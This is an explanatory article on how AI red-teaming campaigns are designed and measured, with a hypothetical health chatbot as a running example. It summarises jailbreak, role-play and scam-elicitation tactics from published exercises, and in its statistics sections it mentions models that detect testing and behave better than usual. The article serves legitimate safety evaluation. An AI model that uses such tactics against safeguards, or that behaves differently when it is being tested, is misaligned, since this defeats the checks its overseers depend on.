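# Structured and unstructured red-teaming: generating test items and measuring AI safety with them

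## What red-teaming is and what a measurement requires

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find the conditions under which it behaves badly. The target is usually a generative model, a system that produces text, images or other media in response to a request called a prompt. Testers usually attack it by writing a prompt designed to draw out a harmful, false or forbidden reply, reading the reply and trying again. Software can also write the prompts. In an open-ended (or unstructured) campaign, testers choose their own targets and methods, while in a structured campaign a written specification fixes some or all of those choices beforehand.

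### Origins and definitions

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the main ideas of red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. The name was in use by the 1960s, when the US military modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour with a "red team" and its own side with a "blue team". Computer security specialists later adopted the term for a group with permission to "emulate a potential adversary's attack" on an organisation's defences, according to a definition quoted by The Forge, an Australian Defence website. Security writers warned early on against treating red-teaming as an audit, because people who expect an audit may share less about their weaknesses. That warning still applies to anyone who wants to use red-teaming to produce a score.

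AI developers borrowed only part of this tradition. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It describes military and security red teams as critics of a whole organisation, including its routines and assumptions. Most exercises on generative AI are narrower. Organisers gather a group, give it access to the system, invite it to elicit bad behaviour and analyse the results. Singh and colleagues also point out that practitioners use "attack" sometimes for malicious acts and sometimes for any stress test. The wider sense is the useful one for safety, because a dangerous answer does the same damage whether it goes to a malicious user or to an anxious parent who worded a question badly.

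Official definitions of red-teaming differ. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" (Federal Register, 2023). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy noted that this is broader than the usual security definition, since it covers more than security and does not strictly require adversarial methods. The order lasted 15 months, according to the Longterm Wiki, but people still use its wording.

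Google instead associates red-teaming with a lack of structure. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, says that red-teaming includes "less structured processes" for identifying new vulnerabilities. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists "structured evaluations, qualitative probing, and unstructured red teaming" as work that outside testers do. In its guidance for developers, Google gives the lack of structure as the main difference between red-teaming and its other safety evaluations.

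The two usages conflict less than they seem to, because they compare red-teaming with different things. The order probably distinguishes an organised effort by a dedicated team from casual testing of a chatbot. Google compares red-teaming with evaluations that run a strictly managed set of prompts through a model, and almost any human attack looks loose by comparison.

Academic writers have not agreed on a definition either. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes red-teaming as structured testing in one sentence and, in the next, describes it for language models as simply a process in which participants interact with the model to uncover bad behaviour. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) gives the main objective as coverage, meaning a view of a system's entire "harm surface", but concedes that the field has no coherent theoretical foundation. In April 2025, the international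 standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red-teaming, including definitions and terminology.

Red-teaming practice varies even more. Feffer and colleagues examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises on systems that included GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Some organisers recruited subject experts, some used crowdworkers or visitors to an event, and some used language models to carry out the attacks. Crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some teams focused on a single concern, such as national security, and others looked for anything "harmful". Only half of the exercises led to public examples of the bad behaviour testers found.

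The survey also divides risks by how much people agree about them. Hate speech is a "dissentive" risk because reasonable people draw the line in different places, while leaking private data is "consentive" because nobody thinks a properly working system should do it. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. Most of the research therefore concerns failures that two competent judges may score differently, which complicates measurement.

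### Structure as a set of separate choices

Red-teaming campaigns vary too much for a division into structured and unstructured to describe them well. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified thirteen dimensions along which the instructions differ. Instructions range from Anthropic's 2022 request that crowdworkers "make the AI behave badly" to those that name one risk area and supply a taxonomy of its subcategories. Time limits run from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some testers only flag a success afterwards, while some automated attackers receive a numeric score after each attempt and use it to improve the next.

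For someone planning a measurement, six choices matter most:

- the target failure, meaning the bad behaviour that testers are to look for;
- the tactic, such as role-play or gradual persuasion;
- the persona or use case, meaning who the tester pretends to be and what that person wants;
- the effort allowed, in time, messages or computing power;
- the success rule, which separates a bad response from an acceptable one;
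- the scoring, meaning who or what applies the rule.

Several of these follow from what security specialists call a threat model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it describes the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise, including the people involved. The threat model sets the limits of the test and defines what counts as harm. One of CSET's examples is a general chatbot that gives false legal advice to users who know little about law or AI, which a team that planned only for hackers would never test.

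The three campaigns below are invented, and all test a chatbot that a health service offers to the public and that must not give unsafe medical advice. Developers have real rules of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes medical advice "that runs contrary to scientific or medical consensus" among the content its policies aim to prevent.

| Choice | Open evening | Dose challenge | Scripted run |
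|---|---|---|---|
| Target failure | Anything a tester finds worrying | Advice to take a harmful dose | Advice to take a harmful dose of any of 40 listed drugs |
| Tactic | Free | Free | Three listed tactics |
| Persona or use case | Free | Any patient or carer | Four written patient profiles |
| Effort allowed | About two hours, any number of tries | 50 messages per tester | One conversation of five messages per combination |
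| Success rule | The tester's own sense of danger | Written dose limits | Written dose limits |
| Scoring | Testers flag their own successes | Two pharmacists | A language model |

The open evening is unstructured in nearly every row, and the scripted run is structured in all of them. The dose challenge is harder to label because its testers can choose their tactics as freely as visitors to the open evening, but its success rule is as strict as the scripted run's. The organisers of the open evening could also combine the two approaches by leaving their testers entirely alone, then giving every transcript to the two pharmacists the next morning with a written rule for each kind of danger that came up. This would barely affect the testers and would give the organisers results they could count. Adding structure to the scoring probably does little to limit what testers discover, but adding it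 to the target or the tactic can limit discovery a good deal because it narrows what they try.

### Why a transcript is not yet a test item

An item is one unit of a test, consisting of a prompt, scenario or goal and a rule for scoring the response. School examinations and most AI benchmarks consist of items. Red-teaming mostly produces transcripts, which are easy to confuse with items.

Suppose a retired nurse at the open evening poses as the carer of an elderly man. She mentions a discharge letter and a missed tablet, and by her twelfth message the chatbot has recommended a double dose of a blood thinner. The health service should fix this. But if its staff send the same twelve messages to a second chatbot, the test soon goes wrong, because the nurse's later messages reply to things only the first chatbot said. The transcript also lacks a scoring rule, because the nurse knew from experience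 that the dose was dangerous and didn't need to write down which doses count as dangerous. It also may not record the model's version, the developer's hidden instructions, or how much randomness the settings allowed.

Selection is another problem. The staff kept this conversation because it worked, and nobody kept the nurse's earlier failed attempts. A collection of such transcripts lists the first chatbot's known weak spots, so it may well make that chatbot look worse than a rival with different weak spots.

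To turn the episode into a test item, someone has to decide what stays the same each time it is used. One option is to freeze a single prompt that contains the whole story of the carer and the missed tablet. Anyone can repeat that exactly, but it loses the slow pressure of the conversation. Another is to keep only the goal, "get the chatbot to endorse a double dose for this patient", and let each new tester pursue it in their own way. This keeps the pressure, but the score then depends partly on the tester's skill. Either way, the item needs a written scoring rule, for example that a response fails if it endorses any dose above a stated limit for that patient.

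### Attack success rate, reliability and validity

The number that most red-teaming studies report is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks that a judge considers successful. A judge may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Formally, the judge J looks at a prompt P and the response R and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. For n attacks,

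attack success rate = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n.

A single run can have more than one correct success rate, depending on what is counted. The scripted run combines 40 drugs, three tactics and four profiles, which makes 480 conversations. If the judge marks 48 of them as unsafe, the rate per attack is 10 per cent. Suppose those 48 conversations involve 22 different drugs. Someone who counts goals, and treats a drug as "broken" if any of its twelve conversations was marked unsafe, will report 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent.

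The health service wants to estimate a quantity that extends beyond those 480 conversations. Statisticians call this the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues build it from three parts: a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack, and an ideal success criterion, s. For the chatbot, s would be a careful expert panel's verdict on whether the advice was unsafe. The judge J approximates s, and often does so poorly.

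Reliability is the extent to which a score would stay the same with other testers, items, judges or occasions. The scripted run might give 10 per cent on Monday and 13 per cent on Tuesday because the chatbot's replies vary at random. Using forty other drugs or a different judge might also change the figure. In the dose challenge, the score also varies with the testers, probably by a lot. These sources of variation are separate, so checking one does not cover the rest. For example, even if two pharmacists agree on every transcript, a new group of testers may do twice as well as the old one.

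Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. There are several kinds of validity, and the chatbot's score can fail on each separately.

*Content validity* concerns whether the items represent the whole failure being measured. Unsafe medical advice includes wrong doses, dangerous drug combinations, advice to stop a necessary treatment, and false reassurance about chest pain. The scripted run covers only doses, so its results support claims about dosing advice but not about medical safety in general.

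*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score reflects the property it is named after. A judge that marks a reply as unsafe whenever it lacks the words "consult your doctor" is perfectly reliable, since it gives the same result each time it is run on the same replies, but it measures whether a stock phrase is present. Chouldechova and colleagues give a deliberately absurd example of a criterion that is precise but has nothing to do with safety: a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". They also observe that most studies of jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) equate safety with refusal, an assumption that other researchers increasingly question. For example, a medical chatbot that refuses to discuss chest pain is unsafe because it never tells the user to call an ambulance.

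*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for other people, settings and systems. The four patient profiles may all represent people who write fluent English and describe their symptoms clearly, which real patients may not do. The team may also have tested the model alone, while the public uses a product with extra filters and a search function. A low rate in the test could then be lower or higher than the rate in real use, and the team can't tell which from the test rate alone.

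### Freedom and comparison

Testers who are free to choose what to try can find cases that nobody listed. The nurse's discharge letter was not in any specification because nobody at the health service had thought of it. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, testers revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Even a single success proves that the weakness exists, whatever method the tester used.

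When a red team finds nothing, the result is much harder to interpret. CSET compares an AI red team to burglars a bank hires to test its vault. If the bank gives them lockpicks and rope, it may learn a lot about its locks but nothing about whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door.

Comparing two rounds of red-teaming requires fixed conditions. Suppose the health service holds a second open evening after an update, and the testers flag half as many dangerous replies. The chatbot may have improved, but it is also possible that fewer nurses came, that the testers spent their two hours on another topic, or that they had become harder to alarm. To rule out these other explanations, the organisers would have to hold the targets, effort and scoring constant, which would remove some of the freedom that produced the discharge letter. Feffer and colleagues describe the same trade-off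 in organisers' instructions. Vague instructions avoid steering testers towards problems the organisers already expect, but they can lead to findings of little relevance to real use.

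## Deciding what a campaign is meant to show

How much freedom testers should have depends on what the organisers want to be able to claim afterwards. A campaign may serve five kinds of claim:

- possibility: the system can fail in a certain way;
- coverage: testers have looked for the main kinds of failure;
- rate: a failure occurs in a stated share of cases;
- comparison: one system is safer than another;
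- threshold: a risk is below a stated level.

Organisers can easily run a campaign that supports one of these claims and then announce another. CSET gives the example of a developer promising to "red-team this AI model for safety". The developer means that testers will try to measure how safe the model is, but people often hear an assurance that the model will be safe after the testing.

### Matching the design to the claim

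An open-ended campaign suits a claim that a failure is possible, since one example is enough if someone else can reproduce it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team investigated whether a language model could run a spoken scam. The testers got the model to accept the aim of scamming people, then connected it to software that let it listen and talk. This gave them a working demonstration, so they didn't need to count successes. Measuring how many people would fall for the scam would take a different study.

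To claim coverage, a red team needs a written list of failures and a log of what testers did to try to produce each one. Without the log, readers can't tell a topic on which testers found nothing from one that nobody tested. A specification can supply the list, and an open-ended round can then expose gaps in it, but neither can prove that the list is complete. Feffer and colleagues call coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery", because the instructions limit which harms testers can find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the range of risks a red team covers also depends on who is in the team, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

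Microsoft's team builds its lists by starting from the possible damage and working backwards to the attacks that could cause it. A health service using this method would start with overdoses and untreated heart attacks, then ask which conversations might lead to them. The team also leaves out attacks that could not work. For example, a small model may be unable to read text in an encoding such as base64, so there is little point in testing it with harmful requests encoded that way.

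Organisers who want to make a claim about a rate need a structured campaign with a defined population of prompts, a sample from that population and a fixed success rule. Testers who are free to choose their own prompts drop the approaches that fail and repeat the ones that work, so their share of successes mostly reflects their own habits. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a model's replies vary at random, so testers who get a single harmful reply may not know how often the same prompt, or a similar one, would work again. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they wrote prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. This gave them a rate for each prompt, but a rate for office pictures in general would also require a fair sample of the prompts that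 people write about offices.

To claim that one system is safer than another, the organisers need to test both under the same conditions, with enough trials to tell a real difference from chance. A claim that the failure rate is below some threshold requires the most evidence. To say that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about dosage ends in dangerous advice, the health service would need a rate with a known margin of error, evidence that the test could have caught the failure, and some reason to think that the test resembles real use.

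### What a clean result is worth

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how hard it is to support a threshold claim by using standard probability theory to calculate how much a clean result, meaning a test with no failures, should change a person's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, but the algebra is short and anyone can check it. The failure rates in the examples are assumptions.

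Suppose a developer tests a model with 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The model fails on either 0.1 per cent of such prompts, which the developer considers too risky, or 0.05 per cent, which it considers acceptable. The second rate is half the first because, according to Kaur, a halving is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports.

The tool for weighing the result is the likelihood ratio:

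likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the model is riskier / probability of the result if the model is safer.

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. A ratio above 1 favours the riskier rate, and a ratio below 1 favours the safer one. Multiplying the odds held before the test by the ratio gives the updated odds.

If the prompts are independent, the chance of passing all 520 is the chance of passing one, multiplied by itself 520 times. For a clean result this gives

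0.999⁵²⁰ / 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77.

For exactly one failure, any of the 520 prompts could be the one that fails, and the model must pass the other 519:

(520 × 0.001 × 0.999⁵¹⁹) / (520 × 0.0005 × 0.9995⁵¹⁹) = 0.309 / 0.201 = 1.54.

Someone who first thought the two failure rates equally likely would put the probability of the higher one at 44 per cent after a clean result and 61 per cent after one failure. Neither result should change anyone's mind much, although someone writing a press release could easily present the clean result as proof of safety.

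Clean results are much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. If the two candidate rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, a fourteenfold shift towards the safer rate. Kaur notes that this clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with exactly one failure. Both results favour the safer rate, because a model that fails 1 per cent of the time should fail about five of the 520 prompts.

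When the safer rate is half the riskier rate p, n clean prompts multiply the odds of the riskier rate by roughly e^(−np/2). Halving p therefore roughly doubles the number of clean prompts needed to shift the odds by a given factor. Shifting them tenfold towards the safer rate takes 458 clean prompts when p is 1 per cent, 4,602 when it is 0.1 per cent and 46,049 when it is 0.01 per cent. If p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts shift the odds by less than a factor of two.

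The size of the shift needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one unnecessarily. The regulator should demand a ratio of 0.01 or lower, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1 per cent and 9,204 at 0.1 per cent.

A simpler calculation, the "rule of three", gives an upper limit on the failure rate without choosing two candidate rates. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983, for trials in which no patient had a side effect. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a limit close to 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 520 clean prompts the limit is 3/520, or 0.58 per cent (the exact formula gives 0.57). This is nearly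 six times the riskier rate in the first example, so the test cannot rule out either rate. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 clean prompts.

Comparing two models takes more data than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. A team can set that limit at 1 per cent with 299 prompts if none of them produces a failure. Kaur calculates that a team would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, using a standard one-sided test. With 520 prompts per model, the chance is 22.6 per cent.

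Showing that a failure is possible takes comparatively little testing. If a reproduced failure has a 1 per cent chance of being a false alarm, Kaur's formula multiplies the odds that the model is capable of that failure by 100. Finding no failures barely changes those odds, however many prompts the team has run, because a model that fails very rarely would probably have passed too.

### Attacks that break every model

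The same reasoning applies to human testers and automated attackers, except that the two probabilities now describe how often the whole procedure succeeds against an unsafe model and against a safe one.

Suppose the health service hires skilled testers but gives them a careless judge, who counts any reply that mentions a number of milligrams as dangerous. The testers break nine out of ten unsafe chatbots by this standard, and also nine out of ten safe ones, because a safe chatbot will repeat the dose printed on a packet. A successful campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9, and a failed one has a ratio of 0.1/0.1. Both equal 1, so neither outcome helps to tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one, even though the attack success rate is 90 per cent.

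If the procedure broke 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of safe ones, a single failed campaign would multiply the odds that a model is safe by nine. Kaur contrasts this with a procedure that breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones, where even five failed campaigns together would be weaker evidence of safety than that single one. These figures are hypothetical, but they show why an attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a red team's worth. A reply that is actually dangerous still needs fixing, even if every other chatbot gives it too.

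To find out how well a procedure separates safe from unsafe models, a team has to try it on models it already knows to be safe or unsafe. CSET suggests that a test of a model's safeguards should perhaps always include a version without them. If the testers cannot break even that version, their failure to break the version with safeguards is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Kaur says developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them. The team also needs the success rate against an acceptable model, which is harder to get because someone must first establish that the model is acceptable. Even good reference figures will be misleading if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

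### The assumption of independent trials

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Real test sets rarely meet this condition because many of their prompts are written from a few templates. A model that resists one version of a template will probably resist the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and using 153 in the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 2 per cent instead of 0.58 per cent. Kaur treats this substitution as a rough guide and recommends that published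 figures use a statistical model of the dependence itself. The problem is worse if the model under test detects the testing and responds cautiously throughout, because all 520 replies would then have that one cause.

Messages in human campaigns are even less independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. In the health service's dose challenge, with its 50 messages per tester, the sample size is therefore at most the number of testers, and it is lower if they share tips.

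Even a careful report can confuse its unit of counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful output on four of 328 prompts. That gives a rate of 1.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate of harmful responses, which matters most to users because responses are what they receive.

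Making a test's prompts independent of one another also doesn't make them representative of real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' queries. Most of those users were not attempting an attack, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. A threshold claim about the public therefore depends partly on the assumption that the test prompts resemble real attacks, and adding more prompts of the same kind cannot test that assumption.

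### Whether red-teaming should produce scores

Some practitioners see red-teaming mainly as exploration and do not think it should produce scores. Bullwinkel and colleagues list "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking" among eight lessons from testing more than 100 Microsoft products, and other teams at Microsoft run the benchmarks. Their main argument is that a benchmark measures predefined kinds of harm, so it can miss new kinds that come with new capabilities. They also stress that risk depends on context, since the same model is much riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Chouldechova and colleagues, who criticise careless comparisons of success rates, also accept that much red-teaming need not produce measurements.

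One of Microsoft's cases supports this view. The team examined how chatbots respond to users in distress, such as someone who has lost a relative or who talks about self-harm. It was still working with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones, so any score at that stage would have depended on a definition of success that the team expected to change.

Others want red-teaming to become a better measurement. In recommendations that draw on a workshop it held in December 2024, CSET acknowledges that current red-teaming of language models cannot quantify their risks. It would like more standardisation, or at least a clear statement of what each exercise is meant to measure. It also suggests comparing versions of a model by how many characters or words of a prompt must change before it defeats the safeguards. This is easy to compute but may be misleading,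 because changing one well-chosen word can take more skill than adding a page of padding. Standards are easier to justify for reporting. Kaur looked at nine public documents from AI developers and found only one harm measure with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

OpenAI uses red-teaming as a source of later measurements. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists four purposes for bringing in outside testers, none of which is to produce a score: to discover new risks, stress-test safeguards, add expert knowledge and provide an independent assessment. For exploratory work, OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions and lets them test as they choose. More structured rounds may specify the subject areas, the threat models and the format for reporting findings.

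Measurement comes after open-ended testing. Testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found gaps in its handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs and used the larger set to build automated evaluations. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, and OpenAI then built an evaluation to detect departures from the approved voices. Cost is one reason to follow testing with automated evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues describe human red-teaming as expensive and its findings as tied to one version of a system, whereas staff can rerun an automated evaluation quickly after each update.

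These positions are more compatible than they sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that red-team findings can inform new benchmarks, and they use automated tools to estimate how likely a particular failure is. They also list standardisation as an open question and warn that individual frameworks are often too restrictive. The remaining dispute is over how much of the testers' work to fix in advance. The safest part to standardise is probably the record of a campaign, including the testers' access, hours, instructions and failed attempts, because a fuller record does little to restrict what testers try.

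### What the EU code asks for

European rules for the most advanced models call for both exploration and measurement. Developers can sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

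The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to evaluate their models for each "systemic" risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These evaluations must include open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The chapter lists red-teaming only as an example of a method, so developers could use a different one for this testing. It sets no minimum number of testers or attempts for open-ended testing, although an appendix suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

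The chapter also requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Its examples of ways to show internal validity include large samples and adequate statistical power. A scripted test can meet these standards, but it is less clear how an open-ended search could, since a second group of testers would explore differently. A sensible reading is that others should be able to reproduce each finding, while the search itself only needs to be well documented.

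Before release, a developer must judge whether each risk is acceptable, which is a threshold claim. The chapter requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, to test with as much skill as the attackers it is worried about, and to leave a safety margin in case the tests did not reveal everything the model can do. The estimate may be qualitative, such as "moderate". This flexibility is understandable, because no feasible number of clean results would justify a precise figure for very rare catastrophes. But it also allows two developers to follow the code and reach the same verdict on evidence of very different strength.

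The table below matches each claim with a suitable design and the least evidence that would support it.

| Claim | Suitable design | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: the system can fail this way | Open-ended or structured | One failure that someone else can reproduce, with the transcript, the settings and the reason it counts as a failure |
| Coverage: testers have looked for the main kinds of failure | A written list of failures, plus an open-ended round to find gaps | A log of the effort spent on each listed failure, including attempts that found nothing |
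| Rate: the failure occurs in a stated share of cases | Structured, with prompts sampled from a defined population and a fixed success rule | Failures and trials counted in the same unit, with an interval that allows for related prompts |
| Comparison: one system is safer than another | Structured, with the same items, effort and judge for both systems | Enough trials to detect the difference, for example about 3,700 independent prompts per system for 1 per cent against 0.5 per cent |
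| Threshold: the risk is below a stated level | Structured, with attackers as capable as the real ones and reference models of known safety | An upper limit below the threshold (about 3/n after n clean independent trials), proof that the procedure can break an unsafe model, and grounds for applying the result to real use |

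## Running an open-ended campaign

Organisers who let testers choose their own attacks must still decide whom to recruit, what to tell them, what to pay for, how to protect them, what to record and when to stop. Each choice affects which failures testers find. An early campaign at the AI company Anthropic is a useful case because Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published their instructions, pay rates and data in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, along with a frank account of what went wrong. The largest model they tested had 52 billion parameters and is long out of date, so its failure rates are of historical interest only, but the problems they had with testers are still common.

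### Recruiting testers and giving them access

Anthropic hired 324 people in the United States, who together made 38,961 attacks. It found 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 17 through the freelance site Upwork. Anthropic did not know what expertise they had. This caused trouble later because some of them asked for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine, and only someone who knows weapons or chemistry can judge how dangerous the answers are.

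About two-thirds of the 115 testers who filled in a demographic survey had a college degree, twice the share in the US population. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not check whether people with different backgrounds found different failures. Organisers can make this check possible by giving each tester a code number and storing it with both their survey answers and their attacks.

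About 50 of the testers, or 15 per cent, made about 80 per cent of the attacks. They averaged more than 600 attacks each, compared with fewer than 30 for everyone else. The campaign's coverage therefore depended mostly on what those testers thought of trying.

Anthropic randomly assigned testers to 12 systems (four types of model in three sizes) without telling them which one they were attacking. This kept testers from seeking out the weakest system and made comparisons possible. Models trained on human feedback, for example, became harder to attack as they grew larger. A few prolific and talented testers could still have distorted such comparisons, so Ganguli and colleagues reran the analysis with a statistical model that allowed for each tester's ability, and the main results held. This kind of adjustment helps with comparisons but doesn't improve coverage, because it cannot add the attacks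 that the other 270 or so people might have made with more time.

Some organisers select testers by skill. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* describes an online contest in autumn 2024 open to any adult living in the US. The 457 people who enrolled tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then picked the red team for a later event from the 30 highest scorers. This probably produces a stronger team, but its members all did well at the same three tasks.

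Arranging access to models can take longer than recruiting people to test them. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes preparing a public contest in 2023 at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, the community that runs the convention's AI events, needed accounts that developers would not suspend when people repeatedly asked for forbidden content. It also agreed to hide the models' names and to follow a disclosure process that withheld the findings for six months.

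### Writing the instructions

Anthropic asked testers to make an AI assistant behave badly. It gave them a few example topics, encouraged creativity and discouraged obvious profanity. Before each attack, testers wrote a short description of their plan. After each message, they saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, so each message had two chances to draw out a bad reply. Anthropic also used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is.

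The instructions did not define "harmful", because the researchers thought the idea was too complex and subjective and preferred to rely on the testers' judgement. This suited a search for unexpected failures but made the results harder to count. Testers rated about 35 per cent of their own attacks as successful, and reviewers who later read a sample often disagreed about which attacks had worked.

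The crowdworkers' freedom also left gaps in the attacks they wrote. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet the researchers found no attack that asked for malicious code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but chose to be less prescriptive, and they say they don't know where the right balance lies. Anthropic's staff also attacked the models informally and found that one would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers' data contained no such attacks.

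Nobody could have found either gap from the transcripts alone. The researchers noticed the first because they knew what the models could do, and the second because a different group of people had also attacked them. Other organisers can easily copy both checks. Before the campaign, they can list the system's abilities, such as writing code or sending email, and afterwards count the attacks on each. Testers don't need to see the list, so it won't steer them. A short session with a second group, recruited differently, can then reveal habits that the first group shared.

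### Paying for attacks

On Mechanical Turk, Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Testers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage of $15, and faster workers earned more. Some workers responded by filling in templates. One template asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce many "new" attacks with little thought. This inflated the number of attacks, but Anthropic learned very little from them.

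A second DEF CON contest, in August 2024, had a similar problem with prizes. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The judges wanted evidence of systematic failure, but many hackers sent in single prompts that had worked once. To keep them engaged, the judges introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 prize for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce single jailbreaks, and they sent in so many that the judges had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the first day.

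McGregor and colleagues think the early $50 prizes did keep one participant from giving up. This security engineer started with single jailbreaks and was frustrated when the judges refused to accept them as sufficient evidence. The $50 prizes helped, but the engineer was frustrated again when the judges stopped paying them for jailbreaks. The engineer went on to win two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but limiting it.

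Paying for breadth is another way to discourage repetition. In the campaigns behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a defence against jailbreaks, participants had to find a single strategy that worked on eight forbidden requests. The payment rose with the number of requests the strategy unlocked, to a maximum of $25,000 to $35,000. When the researchers added up the red-teaming effort, they left out users who had 5 per cent or less of their queries refused, since they might have been using the free access for something else. This rule is sensible but could also exclude a very subtle attacker.

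An open-ended campaign has no list of eight requests on which to base payment, so the nearest equivalent would be an hourly wage plus a bonus for the first report of each new type of failure. With an hourly wage, testers would have no reason to rush. Someone would have to decide quickly whether each report was new, and testers would need to know what others had already found. McGregor and colleagues suggest a public board of successful reports for this purpose.

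### Protecting the testers

Red-teaming exposes people to disturbing material. Anthropic interviewed professionals who manage this risk at technology companies and followed much of their advice. It warned testers about the content, told them to choose only topics they could tolerate and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers, who read conversations that other people had started, could preview each one and skip it. Reviewers earned at least $20 an hour with no quota and shared a chat channel with the research staff.

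The reported effects were mild. On a scale from 0 to 4, reviewers' ratings averaged 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. But these averages come from only 49 responses by 15 people, all in the closely supported Upwork group. Ganguli and colleagues say the attackers also enjoyed the task, based on surveys and informal feedback. These findings may understate distress, because anyone who found the work distressing could have left early or ignored the surveys.

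The DEF CON organisers dropped image generators from their 2023 contest because they thought pictures would affect people more strongly than text. At a trial event, someone had only told an open-source model the ages of three children, and it replied with a detailed story about kidnapping them. The organisers kept a therapist on call at the main event, but none of the roughly 2,200 participants asked for one.

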